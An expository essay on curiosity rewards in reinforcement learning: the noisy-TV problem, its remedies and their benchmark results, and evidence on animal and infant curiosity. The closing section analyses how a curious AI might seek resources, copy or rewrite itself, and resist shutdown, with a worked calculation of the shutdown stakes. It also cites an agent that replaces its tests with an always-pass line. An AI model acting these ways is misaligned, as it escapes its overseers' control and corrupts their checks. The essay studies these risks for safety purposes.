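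*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* proves a general version of this for an ideal predictor whose reward is its surprise, −log₂ p:

expected surprise = information gain + entropy of the noise

The last term is the uncertainty that would remain for somebody who knew exactly how the world works. If a coin of unknown bias keeps landing heads about half the time, the information gain shrinks towards zero and the noise term grows by about the same amount. The reward therefore stays at about 1 bit per toss, although the learner has almost nothing left to find out.

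When the reward is learning progress, the screen gives a reward of 0, because the best forecast has the same error before and after each look. The puzzle gives a total reward of 0.8.

### Hiding the noise or subtracting it

A designer can try to keep the noise out of the learner's predictions. The encoder that Pathak and colleagues designed in 2017 keeps only what helps to identify the agent's last action, but this can fail when the agent has a remote control. If pressing a button brings up a random picture, the sudden change shows that the agent pressed the button. Part of the picture then helps to identify the action, so the encoder may keep that part even though the agent cannot predict it. Burda and colleagues used this encoder in some of their maze agents, and the television slowed those agents too.

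Another approach is to estimate how much of the error is noise and subtract it. Researchers call uncertainty irreducible if no amount of data would remove it, and reducible if more data would. A 2022 method called AMA, which *Beyond Noisy-TVs* describes, predicts both the next observation and its variance, and pays

i = squared error − λ · predicted variance

With λ = 1, the reward for the coin-flipping screen is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, but the learner has to learn the variance first. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* tested this with images of handwritten digits, in which the same 0 always followed a 0, while a random digit from 2 to 9 followed a 1. AMA's rewards took about 400 steps to fall to zero. Until then, they differed between the two cases, so an agent would have preferred the random one for a while.

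Using disagreement among several models as the curiosity reward avoids the need to estimate the noise. *CIG* (2026) explains that separately trained models agree about noise but disagree where they have not yet learned enough. On the coin-flipping screen, all of them eventually predict 0.5, but this takes time. If each of five models predicts the average of its own n flips, the expected variance among them is 0.2/n, which is 0.02 after ten flips and 0.0002 after a thousand. With this variance as the reward, a thousand looks would earn about 1.5 in total. The drawback is having to train several world models instead of one, which could take a lot of computation for a machine whose world model covers as much as a person's does.

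### When progress is only luck

Rewarding learning progress gives no reward for noise if the program measures progress exactly, but the program has to estimate it from particular observations. Suppose a model predicts the flips of a fair coin and moves its forecast a tenth of the way towards each result. It starts with a 0.5 chance of heads, the coin lands heads, and the forecast moves to 0.55. The error on that flip drops from 0.25 to 0.2025, so the program records progress of 0.0475. Tails would have produced the same figure. The model gets this reward even though it has become slightly worse at predicting the next flip. Over a long run the reward averages 0.05 per flip, so a thousand flips yield 50, while the puzzle never yields more than 0.8.

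Testing the model on a fresh flip removes the bias, but the measured progress still depends on luck. If the model's predicted probability of heads moves from 0.5 to 0.55, that counts as progress of 0.0475 if the next flip is heads and −0.0525 if it is tails. These nearly cancel on average. But some programs replace negative rewards with zero, which raises the average to about 0.024, so the machine is again rewarded for watching noise.

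*Beyond Noisy-TVs* proposes Learning Progress Monitoring, which replaces the single earlier error with an average. A second network learns to predict the previous model's average error in a given situation, and the reward is this expected error minus the current model's error, both on a logarithmic scale. On noise the two are about equal, so lucky and unlucky observations cancel out over time. The paper proves that comparing with a single earlier model can give a negative reward even when the learner has gained information, whereas the averaged reward is always at least a fixed multiple of the information gain. The proof assumes simple bell-shaped noise.

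Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from a different total, the improvement in the model's predictions of everything it has ever seen. They show that, if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, this total reduces to a simple reward at each step:

i = error now − error that will remain when training ends

Nobody knows the second number in advance, so another network, the critic, learns to estimate it from the errors left over after each round of training. With a perfect critic, the agent's reward is 0 for the coin-flipping screen and the full 1.6 for the puzzle. If the critic underestimates the noise somewhere, the agent keeps returning there, which gives the critic more examples to learn from and helps correct the estimate.

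### Tests with a button and with half a world of noise

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* compared these remedies using a simulated car on a hilly track with three randomly placed rewards. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced its position and speed with random numbers. The researchers divided the possible combinations of position and speed into 100 cells and counted how many each agent reached.

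| Reward | Cells reached without noise | Cells reached with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus predicted noise (AMA) | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Error in features tied to the agent's actions | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The action-based features did almost as well as the best method without noise but worst with it, as expected when the agent's own actions produce the noise. Learning Progress Monitoring's performance dropped the least when noise was added. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is small compared with the variation between its five runs, and disagreement was clearly better in the version without noise. Even an agent not drawn to noise would have lost time whenever it happened to freeze the car.

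The pattern was similar in a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit. Learning Progress Monitoring explored the most when one wall showed static (1,434 places) and when standing idle brought up a random photograph (1,340). Without noise, an agent that sought situations far from those it remembered did best. In Space Invaders with random photographs, the agent that had scored highest in the normal game scored zero, while the score with Learning Progress Monitoring fell by 3.9 percent.

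Bhaskara and Wang used a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Each square in the left half shows a fixed picture of 200 black or white pixels, and each square in the right half shows a new random picture at every visit. The agent starts on the noisy side of the border and has 35,000 steps. The table gives the world model's final error on the learnable squares, averaged over five runs. Guessing grey for every pixel would give an error of 7.07.

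| Reward | Final error | Time in the learnable half near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Random network distillation on the pictures | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Count-based bonus | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Random network distillation on the agent's position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 70.9% |
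| Curiosity-Critic, given the true noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |

With raw prediction error, the agent had abandoned the learnable half by step 15,000, and its final predictions there were no better than an untrained model's. One-step improvement, which rewards luck in the coin example, did much better but still worse than random movement. Bhaskara and Wang point out that random movement has an advantage here because the grid has no walls and the agent starts next to the squares it needs to learn. Random movement would do far worse in a maze.

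The count-based result is harder to explain. This agent's error was more than twice that of the randomly moving one, even though it spent more of its time in the learnable half. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the result to time wasted on noisy squares, but how the agent divided its visits among the learnable squares may have mattered too. The critic learned quickly, coming within 5 percent of the true noise level by step 400. Bhaskara and Wang have tested it only in this small grid, and say its behaviour in richer worlds is unknown.

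### Random pictures that stay new

Random network distillation appears twice in the table because its behavior depends heavily on its input. It doesn't predict the future, so an uncertain outcome alone shouldn't produce a curiosity reward. The reward for watching the coin-flipping screen would soon fade, since the screen has only two pictures and both become familiar. But 200 random pixels can form more than 10⁶⁰ pictures, so almost every visit to the noisy half produces one that is new to the network. The agent that received these pictures got stuck there, while the agent that received only its position on the grid escaped, because positions repeat.

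Bastankhah and colleagues found a milder form of this in 2025. They built a maze of four rooms and added a random number between 0 and 11 to what the agent sensed at each step in one of them. They compared their goal-seeking agent, which has no curiosity reward, with an agent that used random network distillation and a task reward. The curious agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room, even after finding the goal. The extra time did it little harm, since the noise reduced its success rate by about 11 percent and the goal-seeking agent's by about 8 percent.

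The curious agent also reached 91 percent of all possible situations in the noisy maze, and the rival reached 36 percent. Bastankhah and colleagues count the lower figure as a strength, because the extra situations were irrelevant to the goal. Builders who wanted a machine to learn about nearly everything might disagree. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports that an agent covered every state of a 256 by 256 grid with a noisy region. High coverage like this can also mislead, because it rules out a permanent trap but doesn't measure how much time the agent lost in the noisy region.

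### Losing interest too early

A curious agent can also leave an area before it has finished exploring it. Suppose a learner with a count-based bonus explores half of a long corridor, goes elsewhere, and later returns to the entrance. The squares near the entrance are now familiar and give little bonus. If the unexplored half begins 30 steps away and the discount factor is 0.9, a reward of 1 there is worth only about 0.04 at the entrance. Almost any small novelty close by will outweigh it, so the far end may stay unexplored.

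Remedies for noise can make this worse, because a hard subject can look like noise while the learner's error stays flat. The critic in Bhaskara and Wang's grid briefly made this mistake. For about the first 500 steps, its estimate of the permanent error rose even for learnable squares, because the world model had not learned them yet. The mistake corrected itself because the squares were easy to learn. A person may need years to see any pattern in a difficult branch of mathematics, and a machine whose critic settled on an estimate too early would classify the whole subject as noise.

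### From test worlds to the real one

Success in these tests would answer the objection that a machine driven by curiosity must end up staring at static. Proofs about ideal information-seeking agents had already shown that a curious agent can, in principle, avoid being drawn to noise, and the newer programs show that an ordinary network can do this reasonably well in a small world. But the noise in these worlds is purely random, and the researchers confined it to a wall, a room or a button. A learner in the real world would encounter weather, markets and conversations, which mix pattern and chance. It could also make its own noise at any time, since every computer can generate random numbers.

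Whether something counts as noise also depends on the learner. Burda and colleagues note that a limited learner can get stuck in the same way even in a world with no randomness. A shuffled deck of cards has a definite order, but a player who cannot see that order is as uncertain about the next card as if it were drawn at random.

Some random events also have lasting effects, which makes them look like something to learn. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* analyses a reward for how much an observation improves all later predictions. If a television jumps to a random channel and stays there for a while, seeing the new channel helps to predict the next frame, so every jump earns a reward, even for a learner that already knows exactly how the television works. The paper proves that no reward calculated from a limited number of a sequence model's predictions can match the expected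 information gain in every world of this general kind. In simpler settings, where the result of each experiment doesn't depend on earlier ones, a practical reward approaches the right value as the learner collects more data.

A learner can also choose a lively display over a useful fact. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between two modes, inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves a display switched off. Play keeps the display on, showing random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows. The agent hears the alarm in either mode, but in play mode, as long as the alarm hasn't rung, the agent can't be certain that it never will.

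Viteri and colleagues prove that an agent that perfectly maximises surprise will always choose play. An agent that maximises a particular count-based bonus over 64 steps or more will do the same. An agent rewarded for empowerment also chooses play, because the display gives it control through buttons that influence the digits.

Even a reward for changing beliefs can favour the wrong experience. Viteri and colleagues compare several such rewards and show that the reward can depend more on the path a learner's beliefs take than on the evidence it ends up with. Suppose a learner starts by giving two explanations equal probability, and its reward is the total distance its probabilities move. Finding out the truth at once moves each probability by 0.5, for a reward of 1. If its confidence in one explanation instead goes from 0.5 to 0.75, back to 0.5, and up to 0.75 again, it earns 1.5 and is still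 unsure.

The tests also don't show what a curious machine would do to get the observations it seeks. An agent stuck watching static has little reason to go anywhere or acquire anything. Once its builders fix this problem, the agent needs access to things it can still learn about, and in these experiments it never had to do more than walk into another room to find them.

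## What people, infants and animals show about curiosity

Programmers chose the reward formula for every curious agent described so far, but researchers have to infer from behaviour and brain recordings whether animals and babies have a separate drive for curiosity, what it responds to, and how strong it is compared with hunger or fear. The answers matter for brain-like learners because Byrnes cites human curiosity as a reason to think such machines will need the drive, and because builders might copy whatever signal the brain uses.

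### Exploring for nothing

Early twentieth-century psychologists tried to explain behaviour entirely by the pursuit of physical pleasure and the avoidance of harm, but exploration did not fit this theory. *Natural curiosity* (Nagel, 2023) describes a 1925 experiment in which rats went without food for 24 hours, then returned to cages with food and fresh bedding, and explored the bedding first. In a more recent experiment, octopuses touched food more when hungry but handled plastic toys equally often whether hungry or full, so they probably did not mistake the toys for food. Rhesus monkeys in a 1950 experiment worked at a mechanical puzzle with six catches and levers until they could open it reliably, though they could see it contained no food. Their learning curve looked like that of hungry animals working for food.

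The psychologist Daniel Berlyne argued in 1966 that play and exploration begin too early in life to occur only because they have led to food. Willard Small had reported in 1899 that curiosity outweighed fear in three-week-old rats. An adult animal, however, might explore only because exploring has led to food in the past, just as Byrnes expects an experienced machine to seek information as a means to an end.

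What an animal learns this way can be useful much later. Nagel describes another experiment in which some rats grew up in plain cages and others among wooden toys, tunnels and metal enclosures. The researchers put each rat in an arena with a hidden escape route and chased it with a noisy remote-controlled car. Only rats from the furnished cages found the way out within three minutes. Evolution could therefore have favoured a drive to explore, even though exploring uses energy and is sometimes dangerous.

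Some curious behaviour looks like a reflex. According to *Curiosity-driven exploration*, a 2023 review by Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues, new or surprising events make animals of many species more alert and draw their eyes, whiskers or whole bodies towards the source. Mice sniff at new sounds and lights as well as new smells. The reaction fades after a few repetitions, much as a count-based bonus does. A fixed reflex can turn an animal towards something that has already appeared without any reward, so choosing an action because it will lead to new information is better evidence of a drive.

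### Monkeys that choose to know early

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, gave two rhesus monkeys a choice that did not affect their reward. On each trial, the monkey looked at one of two coloured targets, waited a few seconds, and got a big or a small drink of water with equal probability. One colour brought up a symbol that revealed the drink's size in advance, and the other brought up a meaningless symbol. After a few days of training, one monkey chose the informative colour about 80 percent of the time and the other almost always.

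The monkeys might have used the warning to prepare for the drink, for example by tensing their cheeks to swish the water more pleasantly. In a second version of the task, a later symbol always revealed the size, so the monkeys chose only whether to find out immediately or after a delay. They preferred to find out immediately. When the researchers swapped the colours, the monkeys switched their choices.

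Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka also recorded 47 presumed dopamine neurons in the midbrain. Dopamine neurons behave much like the δ of temporal-difference learning, firing a burst when prospects improve and going quiet when prospects worsen. The recorded cells fired more when the informative target appeared and less when only the meaningless one was available. This difference was larger in the monkey that preferred information more strongly. In the other monkey, the difference was larger in sessions when the animal chose information more often. Expecting information seems to have raised the animals' estimate of future reward, as expecting water did.

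However, a preference for knowing early need not come from curiosity. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka point out that the monkeys may respond to each symbol separately and give disproportionate weight to good news. Suppose the big drink is worth 3, the small one is worth 1, and a symbol's appeal is the square of the value it predicts. The two informative symbols then have appeals of 9 and 1, which average 5, while the meaningless symbol predicts an average value of 2 and has an appeal of 4. A monkey that weighed symbols this way would choose the informative colour even if it had no wish to know.

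*To know or not to know?* (2024) reports that people and monkeys want such information more when they are more uncertain. This fits curiosity, but it also fits the example, where the advantage of the informative colour, 5 − 4 = 1, equals the variance of the drinks. *The value of what's to come* uses human brain scans to support another alternative, that people enjoy looking forward to a reward and like early news because it affects that enjoyment. Activity in one region of the prefrontal cortex tracked the pleasure of anticipation during the wait, and dopamine regions responded when news changed that pleasure. If either alternative is right, the monkeys' preference is a side effect of wanting water, and a machine with an ordinary task reward could develop a similar preference without a curiosity reward, though only for news about its own rewards.

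### The zona incerta

Other experiments used novelty unconnected to reward. Ogasawara, Sogukpinar and colleagues (2022), in *A primate temporal cortex–zona incerta pathway for novelty seeking*, showed monkeys a familiar pattern at the side of a screen. When the monkey looked at it, certain patterns changed into one the monkey had never seen before, and others changed into a different familiar pattern. The monkey got the same amount of juice at the same time whatever it did. All four monkeys looked sooner at the patterns that led to something new.

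The researchers recorded from the zona incerta, a small region beneath the thalamus. Of 103 neurons, 22 were more active when a new pattern was present or about to appear. Only one of 32 presumed dopamine neurons responded this way. They then used a drug to temporarily silence part of the zona incerta on one side of the brain. The monkeys became less eager for novelty on the opposite side of the screen, but their behaviour towards the same side as the silenced region did not change significantly. A general loss of energy would have affected both sides. Weakly stimulating the zona incerta with electricity sped up eye movements to the opposite side, but stimulating neighbouring regions did not.

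Experiments on mice point to the same region. In *A cell type-specific cortico-subcortical brain circuit for investigatory and novelty-seeking behavior*, Ahmadlou, Houba and colleagues (2021) found that inhibitory neurons in its middle part are essential for the decision to investigate an object or another mouse. In *Inhibitory medial zona incerta pathway drives exploratory behavior*, Sharma, Badenhorst and colleagues (2024) traced a connection from this part to a brainstem area that regulates movement, and found that it promotes exploration. Since the same neurons are involved in investigating both objects and other mice, mice may not need a separate social drive to take an interest in each other.

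It is less clear that the zona incerta is specialised for curiosity. A 2025 review, *Zona incerta*, notes that stimulating its inhibitory neurons can also make mice binge eat, and that other studies link these neurons to hunting. Korobkova and Dias (2026), in *Demonstrating the ability of GABAergic cells in the zona incerta*, found that activating them restored motivation in mice after chronic stress. *Zona incerta distributes a broad movement signal that modulates behavior* (2023) reports that the neurons signal movement in general, whether the mouse is exploring or pursuing a goal. The region might therefore energise many kinds of approach. The monkey experiment partly counters this objection, because it compared looks towards novelty with looks towards familiar patterns, and a change in overall vigour would affect both.

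These results suggest that "curiosity" covers at least two systems in the brain. Dopamine neurons respond to the promise of information about a reward, but most do not respond to the promise of a new picture. If the brain controls novelty seeking partly outside its main reward system, it is more like the design by Dupoux and colleagues, which has a separate controller, than like the programs that add curiosity to a task reward.

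### Does curiosity come from the cortex?

Byrnes places every innate drive in the hypothalamus and brainstem. A reader of his essays asked whether curiosity might instead arise from how the cortex is organised, perhaps as a motivation to reduce prediction error. Byrnes distinguished learning to predict from wanting to predict well, but he agreed that the cortex sends signals that help determine the reward. If a connection carrying these signals has a specific job, he said, the choice to assign the circuit to the cortex or the brainstem is somewhat arbitrary, though he usually finds the brainstem more natural.

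This makes the disagreement smaller than it first appears, and the monkey recordings fit this view fairly well. Ogasawara and colleagues searched 17 brain areas for neurons whose activity both predicted new objects and responded to them, and found the highest share in a part of the temporal cortex that helps monkeys see and remember objects. Novelty signals appeared there earlier than in the zona incerta, whose activity was more closely tied to the coming eye movement. So the cortex may detect novelty, while the zona incerta helps turn that signal into action. *The zona incerta in control of novelty* (2022) describes the region as relatively conserved in evolution, with inputs from much of the cortex and strong outputs to the brainstem.

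Other evidence is harder to fit into this picture. The 2023 review by Modirshanechi and colleagues reports that damage to the neocortex typically disrupts animals' reflex of turning towards new things. But damage to the perirhinal cortex, which is part of the area that Ogasawara and colleagues identified, disrupts recognition memory and not this reflex. The reflex may therefore depend on a different source of novelty signals from the one monkeys use when they seek new pictures.

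### Infants and middling complexity

It is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour which signal an animal is following, because new things are usually also surprising and informative. The 2023 review gives an example where novelty and surprise differ. When the series AAAB repeats endlessly, B is rarer than A, but neither surprises a listener who knows the pattern. In a random series with the same proportions, B is also more surprising.

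*The Goldilocks Effect* (Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin, 2012) tested how much surprise infants prefer. Forty-two babies aged seven and eight months watched a series of animated boxes. Each box opened repeatedly, and the probability that an object would appear inside varied between boxes from 0 to 100 percent. The display continued until the infant looked away for more than a second.

The researchers calculated the complexity of each event as −log₂ p, where p is the probability an ideal learner would assign to the event after seeing the earlier ones. If the object has appeared four times in a row, this learner assigns a probability of 5/6 to its appearing again, so another appearance has a complexity of 0.26 bits and an empty box has 2.58 bits. The infants were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising, and least likely when its complexity was about 1.25 bits,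 which corresponds to an event probability of 42 percent.

The effect in this experiment was small and only just statistically significant. Each increase of one standard deviation in the squared measure of complexity raised the chance of looking away by 5 percent. The rise was 31 percent when 30 infants watched objects pop up from three boxes, or 43 percent when the ideal learner also took account of the previous object.

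The results fit a reward for learning progress better than a reward for surprise, which would have led infants to watch the least predictable events longest. There is little left to learn from a very predictable sequence, and there may be no way to learn a very confusing one. However, Kidd and colleagues measured complexity, not learning, and they suggest that infants may also look away to avoid the effort of storing too much information.

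Poli, Serino and colleagues (2020), in *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning*, used an ideal learner to separate these possibilities. The surprise of each event, the overall predictability of the sequence and the learner's progress all helped explain how quickly infants looked at an event, how long they looked and how long they stayed with the sequence. So infants seem to respond to several signals.

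*Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes*, from October 2026, found that older infants' looking times varied with the number of visible edges in a scene, but younger infants' and toddlers' did not. It suggests that infants may prefer more complexity as they get older, as several earlier studies found, though younger infants may also have seen the edges less clearly. A learning-progress reward would produce a similar shift, because a learner that knows more can make progress on harder material.

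*Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (2025) links infants' curiosity to how well they do in early childhood. This link does not show whether more curiosity makes children more capable, because a child who learns quickly may also find more things worth exploring.

### What adults follow

Researchers studying adults have not agreed on a single signal that drives curiosity. Gruaz and colleagues list experiments in which novelty, surprise, information gain, learning progress or empowerment successfully described what people did. Their examples for learning progress include a 2021 study by Ten and colleagues. Gruaz and colleagues think the results may differ because the best way to explore depends on the environment, and each laboratory builds a different one.

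Newer experiments try to separate uncertainty that people can reduce from uncertainty they cannot. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (2022) let people explore without payment and with minimal instructions, to test whether they followed learning progress or novelty. Some of what they saw was noisy, and some changed over time. *Nonlinear modulation of human exploration by distinct sources of uncertainty* (2025) tested 1,001 people in one experiment and 747 in another. It separated learnable, systematic changes in rewards from random variation, and found that people do not simply explore more as uncertainty rises.

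### A noisy television for people

In the artificial noisy-TV tests, some curious agents stayed with a source of random pictures. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test for people. Participants saw a picture with three grey discs below it and clicked a disc to move to another picture. Three of the 61 pictures were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Each participant had to reach a goal five times and knew the goals' values, but not how the pictures were connected.

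Six pictures formed a path to the goals, and two formed a trap from which people had to return to the start. The other 50 served as the television. One disc below the fourth picture on the path led to a random one of these 50. From there, two discs led to another random picture and the third led back to the path. Everyone visited the television at least once, because the researchers assigned the random transition to whichever disc a participant clicked first at the fourth picture.

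In practice, all participants reached the same goal every time, since the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in 100 million. The researchers varied this goal's value, so people who found 2 francs had a good reason to keep looking for something better, while people who found 4 francs did not.

The analysis included 57 of the 63 participants. The 2-franc group took the most steps to return to the goal and spent the largest share of them among the random pictures. Its searches did not get shorter between the second and fifth rounds. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the random pictures. Most participants could later draw most of the path, so these visits were not simply the result of being lost. Thirty of the 57 drew the whole path, from the trap to the last picture before the goals.

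Modirshanechi and colleagues then compared four models of the participants' choices. Three each added a different intrinsic reward, for novelty, surprise or information gain, and the fourth had none. Each model with an intrinsic reward learned separate values for money and curiosity and combined them when choosing. The researchers fitted the models to two-thirds of the participants and tested them on the rest. The novelty model, which treated seldom-seen pictures as rewarding, did best in the whole sample and in each of the three groups. The information-gain model came second. The novelty model predicted more than 40 percent of clicks in the first round and more than 60 percent in the fifth, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

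The results of a 2021 experiment with a similar structure but no random part also supported novelty. *Novelty is not surprise* estimates that finding the goal by random clicking would have taken about 10,000 clicks. Participants learned to escape traps and choose useful actions before they received any reward.

The 2025 result has some weaknesses. Fifty of the 58 non-goal pictures were in the random part, so somebody looking for the least familiar picture would usually have to go there. People in the 2-franc group may also have gone there because they expected to find a better goal, although this does not explain the 4-franc group's visits. The researchers excluded four people as inattentive because they took more than three times their group's average number of steps. Three were in the 4-franc group, and they could have been the people most attracted to the random pictures. The novelty model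 has about 30 adjustable numbers, and Modirshanechi and colleagues describe it as a summary of the data that may not match what goes on in people's minds.

Participants could always click to get another recognisable picture, which is more like changing channels, so the experiment doesn't show that people would sit and watch static. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare the behaviour to scrolling endlessly through videos on social media. Still, copying human curiosity may not solve the noisy-TV problem, because people may have a milder form of it.

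### Faces and voices

A curiosity reward does not specify what to be curious about. Byrnes worries that a machine with nothing else to direct its attention might forever look for deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds, or run a simple mathematical rule internally, and ignore people and technology. Humans may avoid this because babies' attention is already drawn to certain things at birth.

Byrnes cites 1991 research by Morton and Johnson as evidence that a mechanism in the human brainstem forces attention onto faces. For speech, he cites a 2026 discussion in which Brett Reynolds relates language learning to innate biases in attention. *Domain general learning* reports that infants attend to faces, and especially eyes, in their first days. They prefer pictures of a person looking straight at them, and newborns can use the moving eyes of a schematic face to find something at the side. But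 the paper suggests that this last ability may begin as a reflex to follow the direction of movement. Part of what looks like an interest in people could therefore be a response to simpler features.

The evidence for an innate preference is weaker for speech than for faces. Kidd and colleagues note that infants start learning in the last three months before birth, and they cite a 1980 study showing that newborns prefer their own mothers' voices. No gene could specify one particular mother's voice, so babies must have learned it. They could have learned a general preference for speech in the same way, whereas a fetus has no chance to practise looking at faces.

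This early bias makes it difficult to study infant curiosity on its own. Kidd and colleagues chose boxes and ordinary objects instead of faces or speech, and they acknowledge that preferences typical of the species can dominate infants' attention. But to get the babies to look at the screen before each trial, they used an animation of a laughing, cooing baby.

The simulation by Kim and colleagues suggested that curiosity alone could draw a learner's attention to people. We can't confirm this from human development, because babies have help attending to people from the start. The machine's builders could provide similar help. Byrnes thinks it would be trivial to write a program that recognises human speech and to reward the machine for attending to it.

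### Curiosity against hunger, pain and fear

Curiosity can outweigh strong drives. Nagel cites a 1931 experiment in which rats crossed a floor that gave them painful electric shocks to explore a new area, even when they were neither hungry nor thirsty. In another experiment, monkeys gave up some of their juice for useless information about the results of a gamble. Gruaz and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Lau and colleagues in which human adults risked an electric shock just to learn how a magic trick worked.

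These examples show that curiosity can lead animals and people to accept losses or risks, but only moderate ones. The monkeys gave up some juice, not all the liquid they needed, and the hungry rats explored their new bedding only "for a while". Adults who risk a shock to learn how a magic trick works also have years of experience, and some of their curiosity may be a learned goal. Their willingness to take the risk therefore does not measure the strength of an innate drive.

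New things can also frighten animals. In their 2023 review, Modirshanechi and colleagues note that some animals avoid new things, though this varies considerably between individuals and experiments. While an animal assesses a new object, dopamine release in the tail of the striatum, part of the brain's learning system, is linked to avoidance. Researchers interpret this release as a response to how threatening the object seems. Dopamine thus helps some animals approach new things and others avoid them.

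Nagel describes similar differences in a study of more than 200 species of zoo animals, whose keepers gave them blocks, chains, tubes and crumpled paper. One hedgehog only bristled, while another chewed the objects and carried them around. A porcupine ignored everything in the first test but chewed every object in the second while dancing on its hind legs. Fear, hunger or tiredness might explain some of these differences, but the study could not separate their effects.

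No experiment has removed all these other influences, because no animal is driven by curiosity alone. Even studies of curiosity often use food or money to keep their subjects working. The monkeys that looked for new patterns still received juice, and the people who clicked through random pictures knew they would be paid when they reached a goal. Infants have parents who feed and comfort them, and their social drives affect what they look at. We can observe how curiosity changes the behaviour of a creature with many other needs, but not what it would do over years without those needs.

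Drives such as hunger and innate fear interrupt an animal's exploration. A hungry rat eventually leaves the bedding to eat, and an animal may back away from a strange object before it has learned that the object is dangerous. A brain-like learner would not automatically have these drives. Without them, it would need to learn when to stop exploring from its task reward or from its own estimate of what it might lose.

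## How a curiosity reward could lead to seeking resources and self-modification

The reward function of a brain-like learner would contain a formula for novelty or learning, perhaps with a task reward added. Neither refers to laboratories, money or survival, so the learner would not seek these at first. It would come to seek them only if its value function learned from experience that they lead to discoveries.

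### From a reward to a want

Byrnes (2025) explains in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that such a machine would learn in two ways at once. One kind of learning updates beliefs, as when someone hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala and knows something new but wants the same things as before. The other updates desires, as when someone tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again.

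Temporal-difference learning would update a machine's desires. Suppose every session at a microscope brings a curiosity reward of 10, because there is always a new sample, and each session moves the machine's rating of microscope work a tenth of the way towards 10. The rating starts at 0, then reaches 1 after one session and 6.5 after ten. By then the machine wants to get to a microscope, in the sense that it prefers plans that its world model predicts will bring it to one. The high rating also spreads backwards to whatever usually comes before a session, such as a laboratory key or electricity, although the reward function has no term for either.

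A learner can want things it has never experienced. Byrnes remarks that he would like to visit Paris but has never been there. Similarly, the machine might want a microscope larger than any it has used. A capable planner would think of many plans unlike anything in its training, such as founding a company, copying itself to another computer or rewriting its own code. Its value function has to rate each plan by how closely it resembles what has led to reward before.

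### Two ways for a want to go wrong

Specification gaming means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of a program that gets points when its code passes a set of tests, and replaces the tests with a line that always reports success. A curious agent that watches static on a television does something similar, because its designer wanted a machine that learns but wrote a formula that rewards prediction errors.

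Goal misgeneralization means learning a goal that matched the reward in training but departs from it in new situations. Suppose the machine was trained in a building where every locked door had something new behind it, and its value function learned to rate opening locked doors at 10. In a city, most locked doors lead to kitchens and broom cupboards that the machine can predict well, so opening them brings almost no curiosity reward. The machine would still be motivated to open them. If each of these doors lowered the rating by a tenth of its current value, the rating would fall below 1 only after 22 doors.

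A designer who monitored only the reward would notice the machine that opens useless doors, because it collects very little, but would miss the one that watches static, because it collects a great deal. Byrnes also describes the two faults in terms of learning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when experience has not updated the desires enough, and specification gaming occurs when experience has updated them and made them worse.

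### Six months without a discovery

Even a learner whose wants match its curiosity reward perfectly could have a reason to acquire resources. Suppose it can study with its present tools and earn 10 units of curiosity reward in the first month, with the amount falling by 10 percent a month as the subject becomes familiar. Or it can spend six months acquiring better tools, during which it learns nothing, and then earn 30 units in a month, falling at the same rate. With a monthly discount factor of γ, the two plans are worth

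study now: 10 + 9γ + 8.1γ² + … = 10/(1 − 0.9γ)

tools first: γ⁶ · 30/(1 − 0.9γ)

The denominators are the same, so acquiring tools is better when 3γ⁶ > 1, or when γ exceeds about 0.83. If the tools raised the yield by only half instead of tripling it, γ would have to exceed 0.93.

Discounting future rewards may only delay a curious machine's pursuit of resources. If it had to choose once, a learner that discounts heavily would prefer to study with what it has. But it may be able to change course. It could study for a while and then drop the old subject when it starts acquiring the tools. The last column of the table shows how many months it would study before switching if it chose the best moment.

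| Monthly discount factor | Value of studying now | Value of acquiring tools first | Months of study before it switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.2 | 0.9 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 27.0 | 9.5 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 52.6 | 83.9 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 91.7 | 259.1 | 13 |

A short-sighted learner also seeks the tools eventually, because its current subject becomes dull. If both subjects gave a constant reward every month, a learner with a discount factor of 0.7 would never switch. The most far-sighted learner in the table waits 13 months, because it loses little by postponing the tools and still has easy discoveries to make first.

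Short-sightedness has more effect on whether the learner resists shutdown. Suppose the learner has just obtained its tools, and its owners plan to switch it off in a year. With γ = 0.99, the discoveries it would lose are worth 69 units to it today, so it would give up nearly that much to prevent the shutdown. With γ = 0.5, they are worth only 0.004 units, so it has almost no reason to object. One reader of *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, made the general point that an agent without long-term rewards will not care about preserving itself, because it has nothing worth surviving for. But even the short-sighted learner would lose 55 units if it were shut down immediately. A machine that cares only about the next month or two would also be poorly suited to research that takes years.

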